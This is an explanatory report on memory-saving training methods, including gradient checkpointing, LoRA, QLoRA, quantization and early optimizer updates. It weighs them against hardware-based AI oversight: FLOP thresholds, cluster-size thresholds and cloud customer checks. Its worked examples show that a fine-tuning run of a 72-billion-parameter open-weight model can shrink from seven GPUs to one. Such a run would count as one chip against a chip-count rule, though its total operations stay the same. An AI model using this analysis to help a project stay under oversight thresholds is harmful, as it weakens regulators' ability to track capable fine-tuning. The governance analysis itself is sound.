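# Memory-Saving Training Techniques and Hardware-Based AI Oversight

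## What do hardware-based rules count, and what does training need?

Memory-saving training techniques let developers train a neural network with less of the fast, expensive memory attached to an AI chip. The main ones are gradient checkpointing, adapters, quantization and offloading, and together they let a single chip do some jobs that used to need a rack of them. Under hardware-based AI oversight, a government decides which AI projects deserve its attention by looking at how much computing power a developer used, how many chips are in one place, or who is renting them. A rule written to find large amounts of hardware may miss a job that no longer needs much, depending on which quantity triggers the rule.

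### Parameters, tokens and the two kinds of training

A large language model is a neural network, which performs a long series of arithmetic operations using adjustable numbers called parameters, or weights. It processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Training changes the parameters so that the model predicts the next token better. *The Ultra-Scale Playbook*, a guide by the AI company Hugging Face to training on clusters of GPUs (the chips that do most AI arithmetic), divides each training step into three parts. The forward pass runs text through the model to produce predictions. The backward pass computes the gradients, which show whether raising or lowering each parameter would reduce the error. The optimizer then updates the parameters.

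Pre-training is the first and longest round of training. It uses a large and varied body of text and gives a model its general abilities. Fine-tuning trains an existing model further on a much smaller set of data, for instance to teach it medical vocabulary or a particular way of answering. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, a law-journal article, describes such later improvements as needing far less computing power than pre-training. According to the *Playbook*, the Chinese developer DeepSeek trained a model on about 14 trillion tokens, with about 60 million in each step. A fine-tuning set of 50 million tokens, roughly the text of a few hundred books, is smaller than one of those steps.

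### Operations, memory and data transfer

Training uses three resources, and they run out in different ways.

Operations are arithmetic steps, usually counted in FLOP (floating-point operations). A single multiplication or addition is one FLOP. A training run's total computation is measured in FLOP, and a chip's speed in FLOP per second. A slow chip can perform as many operations as a fast one if it runs for longer.

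If a training step does not fit in memory, the run cannot proceed, however long the developer is willing to wait. During training, memory has to hold the parameters, their gradients and the optimizer's records, and for large models these exceed the capacity of any single chip. *MegaTrain* (Yuan, Sun and colleagues, 2026) puts the minimum at 12 bytes per parameter, or 864 gigabytes for a model of 72 billion parameters. Nvidia's H200, a data-centre GPU, has 141 gigabytes of memory.

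The traditional remedy is to spread the model over several chips, which requires the third resource, data transfer. Chips that share a model must keep exchanging results, and they do no arithmetic while they wait for each other. Engineers can often reduce the use of one resource by using more of another. For example, they can discard intermediate results to save memory and recalculate them later, which takes extra operations.

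### Why regulators chose hardware

A government could track AI development by watching data, algorithms, skilled people or computing hardware. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim et al., 2024) makes the fullest case for hardware, giving four reasons. First, hardware is detectable, because the largest training runs occupy industrial buildings with conspicuous power and cooling equipment. For example, an Amazon cluster of 20,000 H100 chips would draw more than 25 megawatts, excluding cooling. Second, hardware is excludable, because whoever holds a chip can stop others from using it. Anyone can copy a published algorithm, and the US government failed when it tried to restrict the RSA encryption algorithm in the 1970s. Third, hardware is quantifiable, because an inspector can count chips and look up their speed, while talent is hard to measure. Fourth,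 the supply chain is concentrated. TSMC makes the large majority of the most advanced AI chips, using machines that only ASML builds.

Hardware-based rules would be of little use if computing power had little to do with what a model can do. Sastry and colleagues note that the two have long risen together. After 2010, the computing power used to train notable models doubled about every six months, while the amount a dollar could buy doubled only every two to two and a half years. Developers made up the difference by spending more and connecting more chips, so a large cluster became a fair sign of an ambitious project.

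That argument depends on scale, though, and weakens quickly as the hardware shrinks. The paper gives a figure of 10.2 kilowatts for a server with eight chips, so one chip accounts for about 1.3 kilowatts, roughly the draw of a hair dryer and too little for a satellite to find. Sastry and colleagues concede in a footnote that changes after training that require little computing power can make a model less safe, and that control over computing power works less well where people can readily obtain a model's weights. They recommend leaving small-scale computing out of such rules, as a safeguard against overreach.

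Lawmakers have based three kinds of rule on this reasoning. Compute thresholds attach duties to a model once its training exceeds a set number of operations, which the EU's AI Act sets at 10^25 FLOP. Cluster thresholds apply to installations above a certain size. A 2023 US executive order, which President Trump revoked in January 2025, set one at 10^20 operations per second combined with fast networking. Know-your-customer rules require cloud companies to identify who rents their chips. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, reviewed the arrangements in the EU, the US and the UK and found that all of them relied on figures that developers reported themselves, with no independent technical means of checking them.

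### How many operations a training run takes

Developers can estimate the total before a run begins, because it depends mainly on two numbers:

C ≈ 6 × P × D

Here C is the total in FLOP, P the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. The rule goes back to *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan and colleagues, 2020). In the forward pass, the chip multiplies each parameter by an input and adds the result to a running sum, which is two operations per parameter for each token. The backward pass takes about twice as many because, as *CWM* (2025), a paper on an open-weight model for writing code, explains, the chip must compute gradients for a layer's inputs as well as for its weights. The total is therefore about six operations per parameter for each token.

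The formula leaves out attention, the arithmetic that relates the tokens of a text to one another. *CWM* gives the missing term as 6 × text length × model width × number of layers, per token. For a 72-billion-parameter model that has 80 layers and a width of 8,192 and reads 4,096 tokens at a time, this term would add about 4% to the number of operations. *Compute-Constrained Data Selection* (2024) found a larger difference by adding up the components of Meta's Llama 2 models one by one. Its totals were 12% above the formula's for the 7-billion-parameter model and 20% above for the 70-billion-parameter model.

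For legal purposes this is close enough. The European Commission (2025) recommends the same formula for some large models in its *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models*, and accepts any estimate within 30%. It also offers a second method, which starts from the hardware:

C = N × L × H × U

N is the number of chips, L the time in seconds, H the peak speed of one chip and U the average share of that peak the chips achieve. The Commission gives the example of a model that took 370,000 hours of H100 time. With a peak of 989 trillion operations per second and 50% utilisation, the total is about 6.5 × 10^23 FLOP.

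### An example run

Suppose someone fine-tunes a 72-billion-parameter model, the size of the open-weight Qwen2.5-72B from the Chinese company Alibaba, on 50 million tokens. The first formula gives 6 × 72 billion × 50 million = 2.16 × 10^19 FLOP. One GPU that sustains 250 trillion operations per second would finish in 86,400 seconds, or 24 hours.

That speed is a reasonable assumption. Yuan and colleagues built a system that trains large models on one GPU by keeping the parameters in the computer's ordinary memory. They measured more than 250 trillion operations per second on an Nvidia GH200 with models of up to 32 billion parameters. They also trained Qwen2.5-72B on a single H200. The example assumes that the speed measured on the GH200 also holds for a larger model on a different chip. The time needed depends on the hardware. An H100 at the Commission's 50% utilisation would need about 12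 hours. A chip running at 114 trillion operations per second, which the same system reached on an older A100 with a 32-billion-parameter model, would need about 53 hours.

Pre-training takes far more compute, even for small models. The Commission lists a 3.8-billion-parameter language model whose developer trained it on 3.3 trillion tokens, using 7.5 × 10^22 FLOP. That is about 3,500 times the compute of the example run, for a model about one-nineteenth the size of the one in that run.

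### Which models outsiders can fine-tune

Fine-tuning changes a model's weights, so anyone who wants to do it on their own hardware needs a copy of them. This is possible only with open-weight models, which *Open Language Models* (Lambert, 2026) defines as models whose trained weights anyone can download and run. Lambert's stricter definition of open-source models also requires the training data and code to be available, but fine-tuning doesn't require the original data or code. Models such as Claude and GPT are closed. Customers send text to the developer's computers and receive text back, but they can't download the weights.

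Outsiders can fine-tune a closed model only if its developer sells fine-tuning as a service, and the training then runs on machines the developer controls. OpenAI is winding down its fine-tuning service. Existing active customers can run new training jobs only until 6 January 2027, according to the notice reproduced in *OpenAI's self-serve fine-tuning availability*, a thread on the company's developer forum.

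How much this matters for oversight depends on how good open models are, and they are not far behind closed ones. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) took the leading open models' scores on an index that combines several tests and found when a publicly available closed model had first matched each score. On 3 December 2026, the best open model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, counting from when Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 reached its level. The best American open model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. The lag grows by a day every day until someone releases a better open model. Kimi's was 64 days when its weights were released on 4 November. Raschka also notes that laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier with models they kept private, which would make the true lag longer.

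In cybersecurity, where misuse is a worry, the gap looks wider. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, an October 2026 analysis for the research group Epoch AI, found that the top open model on Epoch's cybersecurity index, GLM-5.3, matched the scores closed models had reached six to seven months earlier. Kimi K3.1 Pro came out after that analysis, so the figure may already be somewhat high. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) estimated a gap of about 4.4 months by comparing the length of the tasks that open and closed models can complete. Because the estimates measure different things, they probably can't support anything more precise than a range of three to seven months.

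These figures describe the largest open models, which are much bigger than the one in the example run. Ergo, for instance, has about 1.1 trillion parameters, roughly fifteen times as many.

### Fewer chips is not fewer operations

Ergo shows that a model can need a lot of memory but relatively few operations. It is a mixture-of-experts model, so it uses only a fraction of its parameters for each token, about 55 billion, and the rule of six applies to the parameters in use. Fine-tuning Ergo on the same 50 million tokens would therefore take about 1.65 × 10^19 FLOP, a quarter less than the 72-billion-parameter model needs, even though all 1.1 trillion of Ergo's parameters must still be stored.

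Under the Commission's hardware formula, saving memory can reduce the number of chips a training run needs without changing the number of operations counted. Holding the 864 gigabytes of the example run in the chips' own memory takes at least seven H200s. At 250 trillion operations per second each, seven would finish in just under three and a half hours. If the developer moves most of that data into ordinary memory and uses one H200 at the same speed, the job takes 24 hours. The number of chips (N) falls from seven to one, the running time (L) rises sevenfold, and the total operations (C) stay at 2.16 × 10^19. The run therefore counts the same toward a threshold on total operations, but it counts as one chip instead of seven toward a threshold on the number of chips. Recalculating intermediate results adds some operations, but the Commission lets developers leave those out of the count.

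Training needs fewer operations only if the developer uses a smaller model, less data or a better algorithm. Better algorithms are a real problem for compute thresholds. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* cites research in which they contributed the equivalent of doubling the training budget every nine months, and that progress lowers the number of operations needed for a given ability on any hardware. Memory-saving techniques don't reduce the number of operations. The 3.8-billion-parameter model on the Commission's list could be trained on one GPU with memory to spare, but at 250 trillion operations per second its pre-training would take nine and a half years.

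## Where does the memory go in training, and how does recomputation save it?

The 864 gigabytes given earlier for a 72-billion-parameter model is a minimum, based on Yuan and colleagues' count of 12 bytes per parameter. The most common way of training the same model needs 1,152 gigabytes. Neither figure includes activations, the intermediate results that the forward pass produces and the backward pass reuses.

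### Sixteen bytes per parameter

Most developers train in mixed precision, which means that they store some numbers in 16 bits (2 bytes) and others in 32 bits (4 bytes). The chip runs the forward and backward passes on 16-bit numbers, which it can process faster. The usual optimizer, Adam, sets the size of each update from two running averages per parameter, one of its recent gradients and one of their squares. *ZeRO* (2019), a paper on spreading training over many chips, put the total at 16 bytes per parameter. *Placement Semantics for Distributed Deep Learning* (2026) uses the same convention and itemises it:

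| Training state | Bytes per parameter | 72 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Weights (16-bit) | 2 | 144 GB |
| Gradients (16-bit) | 2 | 144 GB |
| Full-precision copy of the weights (32-bit) | 4 | 288 GB |
| Adam's two averages (32-bit) | 8 | 576 GB |
| Total | 16 | 1,152 GB |

This would fill fifteen 80-gigabyte GPUs before they held any activations. The 16-bit weights, which are all someone needs to load to run the model, make up an eighth of it.

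The full-precision copy of the weights keeps small updates from being lost to rounding. In bfloat16, a common 16-bit format, the next number above 1 is about 1.008. If the optimizer adds 0.001 to a weight of 1, the result rounds back to 1, no matter how many times the addition is repeated. A 32-bit copy can accumulate these small updates until they are large enough to change the 16-bit weights.

Some systems do without the copy. Yuan and colleagues' 12 bytes consist of 2 for weights, 2 for gradients and 8 for averages. In *SONAR-MOE*, Mittal, Anand and colleagues (2026) went further and kept everything in 16 bits while fine-tuning a mixture-of-experts model with 6.9 billion parameters. After 2,000 steps, only about a fifth of the weights differed from their starting values, because the format had rounded the other updates away. Even so, standard training in this format raised the model's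 score on a set of science questions from 48% to 53%.

Other developers divide the bytes differently. The *A.X K1 Technical Report* (2026) describes pre-training a large language model with weights and gradients in 32 bits and the optimizer's averages in 16. That also comes to 12 bytes, not counting the 8-bit numbers used for much of the arithmetic. *ChunkFT* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) counts 18 bytes for ordinary training because it assumes 32-bit gradients. *torchtune* (Obozov, Griot and colleagues, 2026) reports fine-tuning all the weights of the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.3 on eight H100s, using about 75 gigabytes on each. That is roughly 8.5 bytes per parameter including activations, so the run can't have kept 32-bit averages or a 32-bit copy of the weights. A regulator estimating a model's size from the memory in a data centre, or the reverse, could therefore be wrong by a factor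 of two.

Part of the standard 16 bytes per parameter is redundant, because the 16-bit weights contain nothing that isn't already in the 32-bit copy. *FlashOptim* (Gonzalez Ortiz, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) stores each 16-bit weight with an 8-bit correction instead of a 32-bit copy, and compresses Adam's averages to 8 bits each. With 16-bit gradients, this takes 7 bytes per parameter, or 504 gigabytes for the 72-billion-parameter model. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model fine-tuned this way scored 74.98% on a mathematics test, against 75.09% with the ordinary method, a difference smaller than the variation between repeated runs.

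### How much memory activations take

The gradient of a weight depends on the input that the weight multiplied in the forward pass. If the input was 3, raising the weight by 0.01 raises the output by 0.03, and if the input was 5, the output rises by 0.05. The backward pass starts at the last layer and works towards the first, so the inputs to the early layers have to stay in memory until nearly the end of the step. These activations also grow with the amount of text in each pass, while the training state stays the same size.

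Korthikanti, Casper and colleagues (2022), in *Reducing Activation Recomputation in Large Transformer Models*, derived a formula for one layer of a transformer, the design behind nearly all large language models:

bytes per layer = s × b × h × (34 + 5 × a × s / h)

Here s is the length of each text in tokens, b the number of texts in a pass, h the width of the model (how many numbers represent each token) and a the number of attention heads, which are attention calculations that run in parallel. The 34 is the sum of 11 for the attention block, 19 for the feed-forward block that follows it and 4 for the steps that rescale values between them. The second term covers the attention scores. Each head has one score for every pair of tokens, so this term grows with the square of the text length.

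Qwen2.5-72B has 80 layers, a width of 8,192 and 64 heads. For a single text of 4,096 tokens, the first term is 1.14 gigabytes per layer, or about 91 gigabytes for the whole model. The second term would add about 430 gigabytes, but current software avoids nearly all of that by calculating attention in small blocks and never storing the full table of scores. That leaves about 91 gigabytes, which is still more than an 80-gigabyte GPU can hold.

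If the developer keeps only the input to each layer, the formula becomes 2 × s × b × h, which gives 67 megabytes per layer and 5.4 gigabytes in total.

These figures are estimates because the formula describes a standard transformer whose feed-forward blocks are four times as wide as the rest of the model, while Qwen's are about 3.6 times as wide. Mixture-of-experts models and other designs require separate calculations. The per-layer figure also excludes the output layer, which gives every entry in the vocabulary a score at each position. With a vocabulary of 150,000 entries and 4 bytes per score, the scores for 4,096 tokens take about 2.5 gigabytes, which is significant when everything else has been reduced to 5 gigabytes. Obozov and colleagues avoid storing the whole table of scores by processing the text in chunks.

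### Gradient checkpointing step by step

Keeping some activations and recalculating the rest is called gradient checkpointing, or activation recomputation. In the simplest version, with one checkpoint per layer, a training step goes like this:

1. The forward pass runs the text through all 80 layers. The system saves the input to each layer and discards everything the layer calculated internally.
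2. At the end, the system compares the model's predictions with the actual text and calculates the error.
3. The system fetches the saved input to layer 80 and runs that layer forward again, this time keeping all the intermediate results.
4. The backward pass uses those results to compute the gradients for layer 80, along with the error signal for layer 79. The system then discards the results.
5. The system repeats steps 3 and 4 for layer 79, then layer 78, and so on down to the first.

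At any moment, memory holds the 80 saved inputs and the full activations of one layer. In the example, these take 5.4 and 1.1 gigabytes respectively, compared with 91 gigabytes without recomputation.

*Low-Memory Neural Network Training* (2019) traces recomputation to work by Griewank and Walther in 2000, and notes that it does not affect a model's accuracy, since the recalculated values are the same as the discarded ones. *Training Deep Nets with Sublinear Memory Cost* (Chen, Xu and colleagues, 2016) brought the method to deep learning in general and worked out how far apart the checkpoints should be. If a developer divides a network of n equal-sized layers into k segments, memory has to hold k checkpoints plus the n/k layers of the segment being recalculated. The sum k + n/k is smallest when k is the square root of n, which gives about 2√n. A network of 100 layers then needs room for 20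 layers' results instead of 100. In the paper's experiments, the memory for a 1,000-layer image-recognition network fell from 48 gigabytes to 7.

The square-root rule assumes that a checkpoint is as large as the results inside a layer. In a transformer, the results inside a layer take about 17 times as much memory as its input (34 against 2), which makes long segments waste memory. By the formula above, the example would use the least memory, about 5 gigabytes, with a checkpoint every two layers, and only slightly more with one at every layer.

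### What recomputation costs

Checkpointing every layer repeats the forward pass once, which raises the number of operations per parameter and token from the usual six to eight, an increase of one third. In the example run, the chip performs 2.88 × 10^19 operations instead of 2.16 × 10^19. Korthikanti and colleagues call the larger number hardware FLOPs and the smaller one model FLOPs, because the smaller one depends only on the model and the data. The European Commission accepts model FLOPs.

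The running time given earlier may be too low, because Yuan and colleagues' system already recomputes activations. If its 250 trillion operations per second include the repeated ones, the example run would take 32 hours on one GPU instead of 24.

The measured slowdown varies around the theoretical third. Korthikanti and colleagues found that full recomputation took 39% more time for one layer of a 22-billion-parameter model. Obozov and colleagues found a smaller slowdown with a 32-billion-parameter model on eight H100s, where checkpointing cut memory from 68 to 43 gigabytes per GPU and reduced speed by 13%. Their chips probably spent part of each step waiting for data, so the extra arithmetic would add less time. Llama 3.3 70B didn't fit in memory without checkpointing, so there was no speed comparison for that model.

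Developers can reduce the extra computation by recomputing only values that take up a lot of memory but need few operations to recalculate. In 2022, those were the attention scores. Korthikanti and colleagues estimated that discarding them would save 70% of the activation memory of GPT-3, OpenAI's 175-billion-parameter model from 2020, for less than 3% more operations. The right choice has since changed for long texts, where attention accounts for most of the arithmetic. For these, *Scalable Training of Mixture-of-Experts Models with Megatron Core* (2026), on Nvidia's training software, advises against recomputing core attention and recommends starting with other parts of the model. The A.X K1 team also chose selective recomputation, after finding that full recomputation slowed training by several tens of percent.

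*Know What You Need* (Ahmed and Oyallon, 2026) presents a newer, approximate form of recomputation. It uses information from the first forward pass to pick the most important parts of a layer and recalculates only those. With two-thirds of the components recomputed, a 488-million-parameter model had 1.2% to 2.5% higher perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts text. Ordinary checkpointing doesn't cause this loss of quality. The test model was also less than a hundredth the size of the one in the example.

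### Updating weights during the backward pass

Checkpointing does not reduce the memory used by the training state, which includes the gradients. In the example, the gradients take up 144 gigabytes because standard software computes all of them before updating any weights. The optimizer needs each gradient only once, so a system can instead update each group of weights as soon as its gradient is ready, then free that gradient's memory before moving on to the next group.

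*FORGE* (Kukreja, Prasad and colleagues, 2026) takes this furthest. Its software applies the update for each small tile of the gradient while the tile is still in the chip's registers, the tiny storage next to the arithmetic units, so the gradient never reaches the GPU's main memory. For an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, peak memory fell from 62.0 to 48.4 gigabytes. Each step was 1.5 times as fast as with a basic version of the optimizer and about 1.2 times as fast as with an optimized one. With the optimizer's averages compressed to 8 bits, a 32-billion-parameter model fitted on one H200, using 134 of its 141 gigabytes.

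Whether this helps depends on when memory use peaks. Activations take up the most memory at the end of the forward pass, while gradients accumulate towards the end of the backward pass, after most activations have been freed. In Kukreja and colleagues' tests with the 8-billion-parameter model, the saving disappeared once a pass contained 4,096 tokens or more, because activations then determined the peak. Checkpointing lowers that peak, and with it switched on, the technique again saved 14.9 gigabytes on an 8-billion-parameter model. With a small batch of two short texts, however, Mittal and colleagues found that checkpointing saved almost no memory and made each step at least 10% slower.

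The Sonar-MoE system applies early updates to mixture-of-experts models, where the experts (the parts of the model that each process only some tokens) hold most of the parameters. It keeps the gradients of only one layer of experts at a time, which cut peak memory by 19% to 22% on two models. Early updates rule out two common practices for the experts. One is scaling down all gradients together when their combined size is too large, which requires having them all at once. The other is adding up gradients over several small batches before making one update. With eight such batches per step, Sonar-MoE made eight updates instead of one and was 35% slower than standard training.

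Gonzalez Ortiz and colleagues used compression to reach 7 bytes per parameter, and adding early updates lowers this to 5 because gradients are no longer stored. Not counting activations, the 72-billion-parameter model then needs 360 gigabytes, which fits on five 80-gigabyte GPUs instead of fifteen.

Liu and colleagues' ChunkFT uses even less memory by training one slice of the weights at a time. It computes gradients only for the active slice and keeps the optimizer's records for the others in the computer's ordinary memory. With K slices, the GPU holds about 2 + 16/K bytes per parameter, which approaches the size of the 16-bit weights alone as K grows. Liu and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3-70B this way on two 80-gigabyte H800s. Their headline figure for a 7-billion-parameter model is 13.72 gigabytes, but the same model took 26.70 gigabytes in mixed precision. The higher figure is the safer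 guide, since the 16-bit weights alone occupy about 13.5 gigabytes. ChunkFT also skips most of the arithmetic for weight gradients, so a pass takes closer to four operations per parameter and token than six, before any recomputation. But each weight is trained on only a fraction of the text in every run through the data.

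## How do adapters and quantization shrink a fine-tuning job?

Most of the 1,152 gigabytes that ordinary training needs for a 72-billion-parameter model holds gradients, the 32-bit copy of the weights and Adam's two averages. Training needs these only for the weights it changes, so a developer who freezes the original weights and trains a small number of new ones saves nearly all the memory they would use. The frozen weights must stay in memory, but since they don't change, the developer can store them in far fewer bits.

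### Training a small correction

Each layer of a language model multiplies its input by large tables of numbers called weight matrices. Full fine-tuning turns a matrix W into W + ΔW, where ΔW is a table of changes as large as W itself. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, suspected that the changes needed to adapt a model to a task are much simpler than the matrix they apply to. They wrote them as the product of two thin matrices:

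W + ΔW = W + BA

If W has d rows and k columns, then B has d rows and r columns, and A has r rows and k columns, where the rank r is small. Training changes A and B, which together form the adapter, and leaves W unchanged.

An 8,192 × 8,192 matrix holds about 67 million numbers. At rank 16, A and B hold 16 × 8,192 = 131,072 numbers each, or 262,144 together, which is 0.4% of the original. The drawback is that the correction can depend on only 16 features of the input, because A reduces the input from 8,192 numbers to 16 before B expands those 16 back into 8,192.

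B starts as all zeros, so at first the model behaves exactly like the original. A starts random, because if both were zero neither would ever receive a gradient. When training ends, the developer can add BA to W to get a model of the same size and speed as the original. Earlier adapters were extra layers that stayed in the model, and in Hu and colleagues' tests they slowed a small model by 20% to 30% when it handled one short text at a time. The developer can also keep the adapter as a separate file. For GPT-3, with adapters of rank 4 on two matrices per layer, that file was 35 megabytes, compared with 350 gigabytes for the model.

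### What disappears from memory and what stays

Frozen weights need no gradients, 32-bit copy or Adam averages. Hu and colleagues cut the memory for fine-tuning GPT-3 from 1.2 terabytes to 350 gigabytes, which is what its 175 billion weights occupy at 2 bytes each. The original 1.2 terabytes works out to about 7 bytes per weight, less than the standard 16. Compared with 16 bytes, the saving would be eightfold.

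Training with adapters still requires activations, because the gradient for A, like the gradient for W, depends on the full input to the layer. The system must either store that input or recompute it, so checkpointing is as useful with adapters as without them.

### Why the arithmetic falls by only a third

Training usually takes six operations per parameter per token, two of them in the forward pass. The backward pass uses two to carry the error signal through W to the previous layer and two to compute the gradient for W. Freezing W removes only the gradient calculation, which leaves four operations. The error signal must still pass through the frozen weights because the adapters in earlier layers learn from it.

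The adapters add very little computation. In *LoRA Without Regret*, a 2025 article from the AI company Thinking Machines, John Schulman put the computation for an N × N matrix with a rank-R adapter at 2N² + 6NR multiply-and-add steps, compared with 3N² for full fine-tuning. When N is 8,192 and R is 16, the adapter adds 0.6% to the computation for the frozen matrix.

With adapters, the example run takes 4 × 72 billion × 50 million = 1.44 × 10^19 FLOP instead of 2.16 × 10^19. Recomputing every layer adds two operations per parameter and token, which brings the total back to 2.16 × 10^19, about the same as full fine-tuning without recomputation.

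Hu and colleagues measured a gain close to the theoretical one. On GPT-3, each GPU processed 43.1 tokens per second with adapters and 32.5 without, so the time per token fell by a quarter.

### Storing a weight in four bits

After LoRA, the frozen weights are by far the largest item left in memory. Quantization stores them in fewer bits by rounding each weight to one of a small set of values, such as the 16 that four bits can represent.

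The usual method splits the weights into small blocks, often of 64, and divides each block by its largest absolute value so that every weight falls between −1 and 1. The software then records which of the 16 permitted values is nearest to each weight. It also keeps each block's divisor, called the quantization constant, so that it can reverse the scaling later. Using small blocks limits the damage from outliers. If a whole matrix used one constant, a single unusually large weight would push all the others towards zero, where they would share a few of the 16 values.

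The spacing of those values also matters, because trained weights mostly follow a bell curve around zero, and an evenly spaced list would use many of its values for sizes that rarely occur. *QLoRA* (Dettmers, Pagnoni and colleagues, 2023) introduced a format called 4-bit NormalFloat, or NF4, whose values are close together near zero and far apart at the ends. Its positive values start with 0.080, 0.161 and 0.246 and end with 0.563, 0.723 and 1.

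Suppose the largest weight in a block is 0.08. A weight of 0.02 becomes 0.25 after scaling, rounds to 0.246 and comes back as 0.0197, an error of under 2%. A weight of 0.05 becomes 0.625, rounds to 0.563 and comes back as 0.045, which is 10% too low. The format allows such errors because few weights are that large.

The constants take up space as well. A 32-bit constant for every 64 weights adds half a bit per weight, an eighth on top of the original four. Dettmers and colleagues reduced this with what they call double quantization. They stored the constants themselves in 8 bits, with one 32-bit constant for every 256 of them:

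8/64 + 32/(64 × 256) = 0.127 bits per weight

For the 72-billion-parameter model, this saves 3.4 gigabytes.

### Training through frozen 4-bit weights

A developer can't simply train the 4-bit weights, because ordinary updates are far too small to move a weight to the next permitted value. This is a much worse form of the rounding problem in 16-bit training. QLoRA avoids it by keeping the 4-bit weights fixed and training 16-bit adapters alongside them.

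To compute each layer, the software converts the layer's weights from 4 bits back to 16, uses them in the multiplication and discards the 16-bit copy. It does the same in the backward pass, so the error signal flows through the reconstructed weights to the adapters. The temporary copy of one of the largest matrices in Qwen2.5-72B takes about half a gigabyte. The chip still does the arithmetic in 16 bits and performs as many multiplications as with LoRA, but it also has to convert the weights.

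The last part of QLoRA, a paged optimizer, handles brief peaks in memory use, which can stop a run even if it fits most of the time. When the GPU runs out of memory, Nvidia's software moves Adam's averages into the computer's ordinary memory, then brings them back for the update. Dettmers and colleagues needed this to fit a 33-billion-parameter model on a 24-gigabyte card. They gave no detailed measurements of how paging affects speed, but found no slowdown for a 65-billion-parameter model with 16 texts per step.

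In 2023 this let people with a single professional GPU fine-tune a large model. Dettmers and colleagues reported that ordinary fine-tuning of the 65-billion-parameter LLaMA needed more than 780 gigabytes of GPU memory, while QLoRA needed less than 48, the capacity of one such card. They trained a chatbot on one in 24 hours, and their settings imply that they used at most about 15 million tokens, less than a third of the example run. They also reported that the chatbot reached 99.3% of ChatGPT's level on a test graded by GPT-4, but that result has held up less well than the memory figures, and the paper itself warned that such chatbot tests were not trustworthy.

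### The 72-billion-parameter model, step by step

Adapters of rank 16 on every weight matrix in the 80 layers of Qwen2.5-72B contain about 210 million numbers, or 0.3% of the model. At the full 16 bytes per number, the adapters and their training state need 3.4 gigabytes.

| Method | Model weights | Rest of the training state | Total before activations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning, mixed precision | 144 GB | 1,008 GB | 1,152 GB |
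| LoRA, rank 16 | 144 GB | 3.4 GB | 147 GB |
| QLoRA, rank 16 | 37 GB | 3.4 GB | 41 GB |

Activations, including the scores for the vocabulary, add about 9 gigabytes with a checkpoint at every layer and one text of 4,096 tokens. In total, full fine-tuning needs fifteen 80-gigabyte GPUs, LoRA barely fits on two, and QLoRA fits on one with memory left over.

The 37-gigabyte figure is for a model with every weight in 4 bits, and real files are larger. *QeRL* (2025), a paper on reinforcement learning with quantized models, lists a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model at 15.2 gigabytes in 16 bits and 5.7 in NF4. The NF4 version is 37% of the original size, but would be 26% if every weight were in that format. This is probably because common software doesn't quantize the tables that convert tokens to numbers and back, leaving them in 16 bits. These tables hold about 2.5 billion weights in the 72-billion-parameter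 model, so the QLoRA total would be closer to 44 gigabytes. A 48-gigabyte card would then have room only for short texts.

Loading the model can take more memory than training it. In *What Broke & Why*, a field guide to training on a small budget, Verma (2026) shrank a 30-billion-parameter model to about 18 gigabytes on the GPU. But the software converted the 16-bit weights as it loaded them, which briefly required about 80 gigabytes of disk space and ordinary memory.

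Once the weights are stored in 4 bits, making the adapters smaller saves little memory. In Dettmers and colleagues' breakdown for a 7-billion-parameter model, the 4-bit weights took 5,048 megabytes and the adapters took 26. Adapters take more memory on a model with many experts, but still not much. *DR-LoRA* (2026) measured memory use of 38 gigabytes per GPU at rank 16 and 40 at rank 32.

### What four bits cost in speed and accuracy

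Quantization is optional for small models. *AQLoRA* (2026) compared methods on a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model. Peak memory use was 19.1 GiB for LoRA with 16-bit weights and 10.1 GiB for QLoRA (a GiB is 7% more than a gigabyte). The saving was about twofold rather than fourfold because activations and other items didn't shrink with the weights. Accuracy was 89.0% with 16-bit weights and 88.8% with QLoRA. At 14 billion parameters, the 16-bit weights alone took 27.5 GiB, too much for a 24-gigabyte consumer card, while the quantized versions took 9 to 11 GiB when loaded.

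The larger drawback of quantization is slower training. Dettmers and colleagues reported no loss in performance compared with full fine-tuning, but later measurements against 16-bit LoRA are less favourable. *FALQON*, by Choi, Lee and colleagues, reports that a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model took 5.45 seconds per step with QLoRA and 2.87 with ordinary LoRA. On that evidence, quantizing the weights nearly doubles the training time for a developer who already has enough memory to hold them in 16-bit form.

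Eight-bit arithmetic can save time as well as memory. Recent GPUs multiply 8-bit numbers about twice as fast as 16-bit ones. But before each multiplication, the chip must find the largest value in the data and rescale everything by it. This adds little time for a large weight matrix, but for an adapter's thin matrices it takes longer than the faster multiplication saves. Applying a standard 8-bit method to LoRA therefore cut the step only from 2.87 to 2.18 seconds.

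Choi and colleagues cut it to 1.80 seconds by merging the adapter into the 8-bit weights during training. Their system keeps A fixed, collects the changes to B in a buffer and writes only the rows with the largest changes into the weights, since smaller changes would be lost in rounding. Its scores on a general knowledge test were slightly above ordinary LoRA's after training on one dataset and slightly below after training on another. All the scores were around 35% on a four-option test where guessing gives 25%, so the comparison is weak evidence about quality in stronger models. Eight-bit weights also take twice as much memory as four-bit weights. The example model would take about 72 gigabytes, which leaves little room for anything else on an 80-gigabyte GPU.

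### Reinforcement learning on one GPU

The training described so far teaches a model to imitate example texts. In reinforcement learning, which developers use to improve reasoning, the model writes several answers to a problem, a program or another model scores them, and training makes the higher-scoring answers more likely. Reinforcement learning needs memory for generating text as well as for training. It also takes more operations per token, because the model must write each answer before learning from it, and writing takes roughly two operations per parameter for each token.

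QLoRA fits such a run into less memory but slows the writing, which is often the longest part. NF4's values are irregular, so the chip must look each one up in a table before it can multiply. *QeRL* replaces NF4 with NVFP4, a 4-bit format from Nvidia with more regular values. Each block of 16 weights shares an 8-bit scale, which brings the storage to about 4.5 bits per weight. Compared with 16-bit LoRA on one H100, training was 1.2 to 1.5 times as fast with NVFP4 and 0.7 to 0.9 times as fast with QLoRA.

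*QeRL* was the first system to train a 32-billion-parameter model by reinforcement learning on a single 80-gigabyte H100, but the models whose accuracy the paper reports were trained on eight H100s to save time.

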